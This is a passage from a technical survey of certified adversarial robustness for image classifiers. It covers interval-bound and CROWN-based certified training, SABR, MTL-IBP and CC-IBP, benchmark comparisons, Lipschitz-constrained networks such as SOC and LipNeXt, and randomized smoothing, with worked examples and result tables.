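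Something similar happens in real networks. Müller and colleagues found that, on average, 26.2% of the ReLUs in their IBP-trained network were active on an unaltered image, compared with 36.5% in the adversarially trained one. In the CTBench experiments at a radius of 2/255, IBP training reached a standard accuracy of 67.49% and adversarial training reached 88.67%. But more inactive neurons don't always mean lower accuracy. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, some newer methods switched off more neurons than IBP did and were more accurate.

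IBP training is also unstable when it starts at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues started from a radius of 0 and raised it over hundreds of passes through the training data, while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to L_IBP. Later work shortened this schedule with better initial weights and extra regularization.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with CROWN usually works no better than training with IBP, even though CROWN gives much tighter bounds on most networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations and certified each trained network at a radius of 0.3, using the relaxation it was trained with. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinarily trained network as the radius grew.

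| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

hBox uses intervals only for unstable neurons and tracks everything else exactly. CROWN-IBP (R) takes the hidden neurons' limits from IBP and computes only the final bound with CROWN. DeepZ gives each neuron's lower line the same slope as its upper line.

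The problem must lie in the optimisation. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it can certify any network that IBP can, and the best network for hBox is at least as good as the best one for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues proposed two reasons why gradient descent fails to find the best network for hBox.

One problem is that the CROWN bound can be discontinuous in the network's weights. Take a single neuron y = max(0, x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1. CROWN sets the slope of the lower line to 0 or 1, depending on which side of zero has the larger part of the range of x + w. For w between −1 and 0, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on y is 1. For w just above 0, the slope is 1 and the bound is w, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. If training lowers w to reduce the bound, the bound jumps back to 1 when w crosses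 zero. The bound is flat there, so no gradient moves w back. The IBP bound has no such jump.

The other is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights shift in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. In CROWN and DeepZ, the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), depends on the weights, and each layer compounds the effect. The final bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree, in the worst case, reaches 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

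IBP did best in five of six comparisons across four datasets. The exception was a fully connected network for images of clothing, on which CROWN-IBP (R) led by 41.1% to 40.4%. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because the relaxations also differ in other ways. A more controlled test compared two versions of IBP with deliberately widened bounds. One widened the bounds by a constant amount. The other widened them by less, but the amount jumped as the weights changed. The second version did better when there were few jumps (81.8% against 80.0%), as its tighter bounds would suggest, but fell to 57.0% when the jumps were very frequent.

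The best evidence comes from removing the suspected causes. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, and that its local optima are less sharp. Smoothing raised certified accuracy with DeepPoly from 90.04% to 91.88%, above the 91.23% that IBP reached with ordinary training. It lowered IBP's certified accuracy to 90.46%. These results support the optimisation account well, but DeepPoly's margin over plain IBP is small, and the leading methods for ReLU networks still use IBP bounds.

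### SABR: interval bounds on a small box

Since IBP bounds are easy to train on but too loose, another option is to apply them to a smaller region. Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, works as follows for each training image x:

1. Run a PGD attack to find a point x* in the ball of radius ε where the loss is high.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move x* to the nearest point x′ for which the whole box of radius τ around x′ lies inside the original ball.
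4. Compute the IBP loss over this small box and update the weights.

With λ = 1 this is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. In the toy network with w = 1, suppose λ = 0.1 and the attack finds (1, 1). The small box runs from 0.8 to 1 in both coordinates. IBP gives a lower bound on f of 0.3 on this box, compared with −1.5 on the full square. The true minimum is 0.5. The loss is 0.55 instead of 1.70. For other values of w near 1, the small-box bound is 0.5 − 0.2w, so the pressure to discard x₂ is a tenth of what it was with the full square.

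In deep networks, shrinking the box reduces the looseness more than proportionally. Most neurons in a trained network are inactive. They usually stay inactive when the box is small, so their output range has zero width, but a large box makes many of them unstable, and part of its width then carries through to their outputs. Müller and colleagues proved that when most neurons are inactive, the average output width of a ReLU layer grows faster than linearly with the input width.

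The SABR loss is not an upper bound on L*, because the worst point may lie outside the small box. This doesn't weaken the final certificates, which come from a verifier that checks the entire ball after training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% standard accuracy and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for the best published IBP results. At 8/255, certified accuracy was only slightly higher, at 35.13% compared with 34.97%.

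These gains depend on the branch-and-bound verifiers of the previous section. As λ fell, the share of images that IBP could certify dropped quickly, even though training had used IBP bounds. MN-BaB's certified accuracy rose at first, because the networks were more accurate and MN-BaB could still prove them robust. It declined only when λ became too small. For networks trained with λ = 1, the choice of verifier made little difference.

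### Blending the two losses: CC-IBP and MTL-IBP

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) argued in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that the important feature of a loss is one setting that moves it continuously from L_adv to L_IBP, and that the small box isn't essential. They call such a loss expressive. SABR qualifies, with λ as the setting, and so do two simpler formulas.

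MTL-IBP averages the losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP.

CC-IBP averages the leads before computing the loss:

L_CC = ln(1 + Σ e^(−cᵢ)),  cᵢ = (1 − α)·aᵢ + α·bᵢ,

where aᵢ is the lead over class i at the point the attack found and bᵢ is again IBP's lower bound. In the toy network with w = 1 and α = 0.1, the blended lead is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.3, so L_CC is 0.55, the same as for SABR above. L_MTL is 0.60. It is never smaller than L_CC for the same α, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the leads.

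The best α depends strongly on the radius. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it was about 0.5 for both losses. At 2/255 it was about 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, so a small share of L_IBP was enough to make the networks verifiable. De Palma and colleagues also found that, contrary to a common assumption, a loss closer to the true worst case does not always train a better network. They estimated the worst-case loss with branch and bound on images held out from training. At 2/255, the best networks came from losses that overestimated it, even though other settings of α matched it more closely.

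On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP reached 80.09% standard and 63.78% certified accuracy, slightly better than SABR's published figures. The improvement was much larger on TinyImageNet at 1/255, where CC-IBP certified 26.39% of the images, compared with 22.16% for the best earlier method. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR just as carefully on that dataset, it performed about as well as the new losses. Much of the apparent progress had therefore come from tuning. They also chose their settings on the test images, which they describe as standard practice. Each certificate is still valid, but the reported accuracies may be somewhat optimistic for new images.

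### What equal tuning changed

CTBench was an attempt to separate better methods from better tuning. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, gave them the same network design, and tuned each one systematically. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization, a step that rescales values inside the network during training. The CIFAR-10 results, in percent, were:

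| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Empirical robust, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Empirical robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | ≈0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | ≈0 | 35.93 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

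At the smaller radius, the newer methods keep a clear advantage, with MTL-IBP's certified accuracy 8.4 points above IBP's. At 8/255, they lead by only 0.13 points in certified accuracy, but their standard accuracy is higher. The effect of tuning is clearest on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where IBP's published certified error was 8.15% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best newer method. With equal tuning, the difference fell to 2.48%.

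Each "≈0" entry is based on only ten images. For IBP, certified and empirical robust accuracy are nearly equal, so for almost every image, either the verifier proves robustness or an attack succeeds. For MTL-IBP, the gap is 3.3 points at 2/255.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks for MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and found that 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of them. If the failures were independent, there would have been almost no such images. Some images are apparently hard for every current method, so combining several certified networks would probably help little.

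CTBench still compares only one version of each method, often one tuned for certified accuracy at the expense of standard accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, instead searched for each method's full range of best trade-offs, the settings at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. For most methods, they found better settings than those previously reported. No method was best across the whole range. SABR was generally better where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. Recent progress again looked smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially at larger radii.

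Newer work tries to recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training preserves. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains one network adversarially and uses it as the teacher for a second. The second network trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher in its last hidden layer. The penalty blends the difference at an attacked input with an IBP upper bound on the difference anywhere in the ball. This method, CC-Dist, improved the trade-off between standard accuracy and certified robustness on standard image benchmarks, and the second network far surpassed its teacher in certified robustness. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, CC-Dist generally kept higher standard accuracy, while their own teacher-based method, AD-CERT, certified more images.

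### When the verifier runs out of time

Methods that rely less on IBP bounds produce networks that are more accurate but harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The 2026 competition drew one of its benchmarks from these networks. For each network, α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All figures in the table are percentages, and the upper limit is the sum of the certified and undecided images.

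| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
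| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

The wide network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 may well be more robust than the standard one, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Its true robust accuracy could be between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's between 66.04% and 72.62%.

Subtracting the upper limit from standard accuracy gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that have a known adversarial example. This share is 10.92% for the standard network and 10.76% for the wide one, so the wide network was no easier to fool. Its lower certified accuracy comes entirely from its 1,433 timeouts, more than twice the standard network's 658. The verifier spent over 16 days of computing time on those 1,433 images without settling them.

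## Networks whose design limits their sensitivity

If a network has a known limit on how much its scores can change when the input changes, the margin at x directly gives a certified radius, so no verifier is needed. Building an accurate network with such a limit is difficult.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

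‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. Let F be the list of class scores, and measure both sides in the ℓ2 norm. If an attacker changes the input by a vector of length ε, the list of scores moves by a vector of length at most Lε. The worst such movement for the predicted class c lowers its score by Lε/√2 and raises a rival's score by the same amount, so c's lead shrinks by √2·Lε. The prediction therefore cannot change for any ε below

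margin / (L√2).

A margin of 0.4 with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.283. Most papers on these networks test at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, so this certificate easily covers the first radius and barely covers the second. In the ℓ∞ norm, every score can move by the full Lε, so the radius is margin/(2L).

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the ℓ2 constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and for a ReLU it is 1. In the toy network from the earlier sections, the first layer, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, stretches every vector by √2. The output f = 2.5 − y₁ − y₂ also has constant √2, so the product is 2. At (0, 0) the margin f is 2.5. Because f is a single function and not a pair of scores, the certified radius is the margin divided by the constant,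 2.5/2 = 1.25. This radius is exact, since f reaches 0 at (1.25, 0).

The product is exact here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. In an ordinary network, it is usually too large to be useful. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 100. This overestimate grows exponentially with depth. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a product of 59,049, and a margin of 10 then certifies a radius of about 0.0001.

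A more accurate estimate of L would not solve the problem for an ordinary network, because the network really is that sensitive. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from 10.2 at the image to 0 at a distance of about 0.07, so any valid certified radius for this image must be less than half of 36/255. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

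### Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz

The usual design gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is at most 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest stretch factor achieves this, but the matrix then shrinks vectors in most other directions. Ten layers that each shrink a vector to 80% of its length leave about 11% of the original, which makes the margins small and weakens the gradients used in training. An orthogonal matrix avoids this problem because it preserves the length of every vector. ReLUs also shorten vectors, by setting negative values to zero, so many of these networks use an activation called MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs, turning (1, 3) into (3, 1).

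The oldest of the three main ways to get orthogonal weights adds a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, which is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. With the right step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone turns a stretch factor σ into σ(1 + (1 − σ²)/2), so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. But the classification loss pulls the weights away from orthogonality at every step, so they end up only close to orthogonal and their stretch factors are no longer guaranteed to be at most 1.

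Parameterisation removes this conflict. The optimiser adjusts free numbers θ, and a fixed map turns them into weights that are orthogonal for every θ. One such map is

W = exp(θ − θᵀ),  where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix A = θ − θᵀ satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of exp(A) is therefore exp(−A), which is also its inverse, and a matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal. For example, if θ has the rows (0.3, −0.2) and (0.5, 0.1), then A has the rows (0, −0.7) and (0.7, 0), and W has the rows

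(cos 0.7, −sin 0.7) ≈ (0.765, −0.644)
(sin 0.7, cos 0.7) ≈ (0.644, 0.765),

a rotation by 0.7 radians. The drawback is computing time. The program has to evaluate the map in every layer at every training step, and compute gradients through it. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) extend this map to convolutional layers by cutting off the series after a few terms. They apply the series to each input anew, so the network is also slower in use.

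The third way is to start with orthogonal weights and make every update a rotation, W ← W·exp(A), with a small A that satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The weights then stay orthogonal, and small updates need very few terms of the power series for exp(A). Stopping after A²/2 stretches vectors by 3% if the rotation is 0.7 radians, but only by about one part in a billion if it is 0.01.

### Training for wide margins

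A network can be 1-Lipschitz and still have certified radii too small to be useful. Dividing all its scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same and keeps the Lipschitz constant below 1, but it divides every certified radius by 1,000. The standard cross-entropy loss does not reliably prevent small margins, because its gradient shrinks once the correct class scores well above the others.

Designers therefore put the target radius into the loss. The hinge loss max(0, √2·ε − margin) is positive for every image whose certified radius is below ε. Other designers subtract √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that this score has to exceed the others by at least that much. More recent versions set the subtracted amount according to the highest-scoring incorrect class, or reduce the weight of images whose margins already exceed the target.

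### Singla and colleagues: freeing the last layer

Two papers at ICLR 2022 improved networks whose design limits their sensitivity, one for ℓ2 and one for ℓ∞ perturbations. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) made three changes to networks with SOC layers and MaxMin activations.

The first concerns the last layer, which has one row of weights per class. If the layer is orthogonal, its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Training can then raise a class's score only by turning its row, and the other rows must turn with it to stay perpendicular. On CIFAR-100, learning about one class therefore disturbs the other 99.

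Singla and colleagues dropped the requirement that the rows be perpendicular. Everything before the last layer is still 1-Lipschitz, and c's lead over class i depends on that earlier output only through the difference of two rows, W_c − W_i. A change of length ε can therefore reduce the lead by at most ‖W_c − W_i‖·ε, and the certified radius is

the minimum over i of (lead over class i) / ‖W_c − W_i‖.

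If the rows are perpendicular and have length 1, the denominator is √2, which gives the old formula. If two rows of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, the denominator is 1, so a lead of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.212. The rows are still restricted to length 1 because unrestricted rows grew long in training and made the certificates smaller.

The second change replaces MaxMin with the more general Householder activation. For a unit vector v, it leaves z alone if v·z > 0 and otherwise reflects it to z − 2(v·z)v. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the two values, so the activation is MaxMin. The network learns the angle of v for each pair of channels. Singla and colleagues proved that a continuous function made of orthogonal linear pieces can only change from one piece to the next by such a reflection, which leaves few alternatives.

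The third change subtracts a multiple of the certified radius from the loss, for correctly classified images only. The results for 15-layer networks, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Network | Standard | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SOC with MaxMin | 42.92 | 28.81 | 17.93 | 10.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | + free last layer | 47.72 | 33.52 | 21.89 | 13.76 |
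| CIFAR-100 | + Householder | 47.72 | 33.97 | 22.45 | 13.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | + radius in the loss | 47.61 | 34.54 | 23.16 | 15.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC with MaxMin | 76.68 | 61.36 | 44.28 | 29.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | + Householder | 77.41 | 61.92 | 45.60 | 31.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | + radius in the loss | 76.39 | 62.96 | 48.47 | 35.47 |

On CIFAR-100, most of the gain comes from changing the last layer. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the CIFAR-10 rows don't include it. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 is at 108/255 and comes mainly from rewarding the certified radius directly. The Householder activation mattered most in very deep networks. At 108/255, it added 4.35 points with 40 layers but nothing with 20.

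Even with these changes, depth did not pay. The 40-layer network for CIFAR-10 had lower standard and certified accuracy than the 15-layer one.

### Distance neurons for ℓ∞ perturbations

ℓ2 certificates are of little help against ℓ∞ attackers, whose changes to a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 can be about four times as long as the largest radius in the table above. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) introduced a neuron that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm by construction. Instead of a weighted sum, it computes a distance:

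u(x) = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

With w = (0.1, 0.7) and b = 0, the input (0.5, 0.6) differs from w by 0.4 and 0.1, so the neuron outputs the larger difference, 0.4. Changing each input coordinate by at most ε changes each difference, and therefore the largest one, by at most ε. Layers of these neurons therefore form a 1-Lipschitz network without any constraint on the weights, and the certified radius is half the margin.

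The first such networks did no better than conventional ones. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), the second of the ICLR 2022 papers, first shows that the architecture was not the cause. Suppose that any two images with different labels in a dataset are more than 2r apart. Then a two-layer distance network with one hidden neuron per image can classify the whole dataset correctly with a certified radius of r. It stores every image and picks the class of the nearest one. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times 8/255. Poor results on the training images must therefore come from the training method. The theorem doesn't guarantee high test accuracy, because a network that memorises its training images may do badly on new ones.

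The trouble began with the gradient. Only the largest difference affects a distance neuron's output, so at each step the gradient is zero for all but one of its weights. The earlier work got round this by training with the smoother ℓp distance, (Σ|xᵢ − wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and raising p from 8 to 1,000. As p grows, this approaches the ℓ∞ distance. But for finite p, a neuron with d inputs has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of d^(1/p), not 1. For six layers with 3,072 inputs and 5,120 neurons per hidden layer, the bound at p = 8 is

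3,072^(1/8) × 5,120^(5/8) ≈ 568.

At the start of training, a wide margin therefore guaranteed almost no robustness, and as p rose, the margins shrank sharply. The earlier work had used a hinge loss with a target margin of 80/255, although 16/255 is enough to certify a radius of 8/255. At the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images met the target. For an image below the target, the hinge loss is the target minus the margin, so training was in effect maximising the average margin. Raising one image's margin from 20/255 to 40/255 reduced the loss as much as raising two images' margins from 6/255 to 16/255, although only the second change would make more images certifiable. Lowering the target gave worse results, because training then stopped widening margins while the Lipschitz constant was still large.

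Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss with a sum of two terms:

λ·(cross-entropy of the scores times s) + min(1, max(0, 1 − margin/θ)).

Here s is a learned scale and θ is the target margin. Cross-entropy has no fixed target, so it keeps widening margins while the constant is large. As p rises, λ falls towards zero, and the second term takes over. That term is flat for misclassified images, so training concentrates on correct ones whose margins are still too small. The CIFAR-10 results with the same architecture, in percent, were:

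| ℓ∞ radius | Standard, old loss | Standard, new loss | Certified, old loss | Certified, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.33 | 60.61 | 50.94 | 54.12 |
| 8/255 | 56.80 | 54.30 | 33.30 | 40.06 |
| 16/255 | 55.05 | 48.50 | 19.28 | 29.04 |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the new network kept 41.84% accuracy under PGD attacks, so the simple margin certificate underestimated its robust accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points.

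The result still stands out. In the CTBench experiments at 8/255, the MTL-IBP network had almost the same standard accuracy as the distance network but only 36.02% accuracy under attack, so its certified accuracy could not have reached 40% even with a perfect verifier. SortNet, a successor to the distance network, has reached 40.39%, and 41.78% with computer-generated training images. At 2/255, however, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is ten points higher than the distance network's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on sensitivity brings little benefit when the perturbations are very small, while distance networks remain harder to train than conventional ones.

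### LipNeXt, larger networks and generated images

For several years, ℓ2 networks of this kind remained small and did badly on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced LiResNet and reported the first non-trivial certified accuracy on ImageNet from a method that doesn't use randomness. LiResNet mainly changed the residual block, which adds a layer's output to its input. If the added branch g is nonlinear, the usual bound on the Lipschitz constant of x + g(x) is 1 plus the constant of g. LiResNet uses a linear branch, so x + Wx is the single matrix I + W applied to x, and the constant of that matrix can be much smaller than the usual bound. For example, if W halves every vector and reverses its direction, the usual bound is 1.5, but the true constant is 0.5.

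Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used rotation updates to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Their program sets the number of terms in the series used to compute each update according to the update's size. After each pass through the data, it resets the weights to the nearest orthogonal matrix so that small errors do not build up.

Rotation updates work on matrices, and nobody knows of a version for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore drops convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one position in each of the four directions, undoes the first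 mixing and applies a second orthogonal matrix. It then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages, and all come from the comparison by Hu and colleagues. The first row gives the figures that Singla and colleagues reported for a 20-layer network. AOL and BRONet are other designs with orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers, and "generated" means that training also used images produced by a diffusion model.

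| Network | Parameters | Generated | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC, 20 layers | 27M | no | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
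| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

More training data helped more than a better architecture. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. With those images, seven older kinds of layer, from penalties to SOC, all scored between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255, so the method of keeping layers 1-Lipschitz now makes little difference to accuracy. Without the generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at 108/255 because it overfitted the small dataset. Further gains may require much more data, though. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

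On ImageNet the advantage of size is also smaller than it first appears:

| Network | Parameters | Generated | Standard | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy only half a percentage point higher than that of BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and was trained with generated data. A fairer comparison would train LipNeXt with generated data too, but nobody has reported that result on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for a radius of 1 and raised certified accuracy at that radius from LiResNet's 14.2% to 22.4%. Randomized smoothing had already passed 50% at that radius by 2023, although its certificates hold only with high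 probability.

These radii are small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about two thirds of a step on the 8-bit brightness scale. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change moves each value by less than a tenth of a step.

### Why attention has no finite constant

LipNeXt takes its overall layout from LiResNet and only some design ideas from transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. It leaves out attention, the central component of transformers. An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. It computes the weights from products of the items, so its sensitivity depends on how large the inputs are.

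Three items, each a single number, are enough to show it. Let them be 0, s and −s, and let the weight of item j in the average for item i be proportional to exp(xᵢ·xⱼ). For the first item all products are 0, so the three weights are equal and the output is 0. Now raise the first item from 0 to a small number h. The weight of s goes up, the weight of −s goes down, and the output becomes about

h·(1 + 2s²)/3.

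The layer magnifies the change by a factor of 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. No single L works for all inputs. If the inputs are bounded, a finite L exists, but in this example it grows with the square of the bound. Layer normalisation, which transformers use to keep values in a fixed range, also magnifies changes without limit when the values in an item are nearly equal.

One substitute for standard attention computes the weights from negative squared distances instead of products. This makes the layer Lipschitz, but its bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every problematic component of the transformer. It compares items by the angle between them, uses a normalisation that only subtracts the mean, and scales down the residual branches. These changes help stabilise training, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer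 at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

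## Randomized smoothing and certificates that hold with high probability

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the method makes changes only before the input layer and after the output layer. It therefore works with almost any architecture, including the transformers that Lipschitz-bounded designs cannot yet handle.

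### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each input coordinate. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

Suppose f returns class c on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above ½. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then returns c at every point within an ℓ2 distance of

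R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.163. Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same construction.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would be worst for the defender. If the attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. The region where f returns c has probability at least p under the old noise, and the question is how small its probability can be under the new noise. At a point z, the new density divided by the old one is

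exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst region therefore collects its probability p from the points furthest back, where the ratio is smallest, and ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Moving the centre by δ brings it closer by ‖δ‖, so the region's new probability is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this exceeds ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With the numbers above, a change of length 1 leaves class c with at least 62.8% of the vote, and a change of length 1.163 may reduce it to 50%.

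The worst case is a linear classifier, for which the radius is exact. The linear example from the first section, where class c leads by 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.2, has a safe ℓ2 radius of 0.139 at (0.5, 0.6). Under noise with σ = 0.1, the lead has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1·√13 ≈ 0.361. This gives p = Φ(1.387) ≈ 0.917 and R = 0.1 × 1.387 ≈ 0.139, and any other σ gives the same radius. Other base classifiers may be robust beyond R, but the class probabilities alone are not enough to prove it.

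Smoothing is also a way to build a Lipschitz-bounded function. If p_c(x) is the probability of class c, the score σΦ⁻¹(p_c(x)) is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm whatever the base classifier is. An attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up's by at most ε each, so the radius is half the difference between the two scores:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the simpler formula, but it certifies a smaller radius when the remaining probability is split among several classes. With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, while the simpler one gives no certificate.

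### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of x and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns that class. Reusing the first copies would bias the count in favour of the class they selected.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the class's true probability. The bound may be too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
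4. If p is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.145. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

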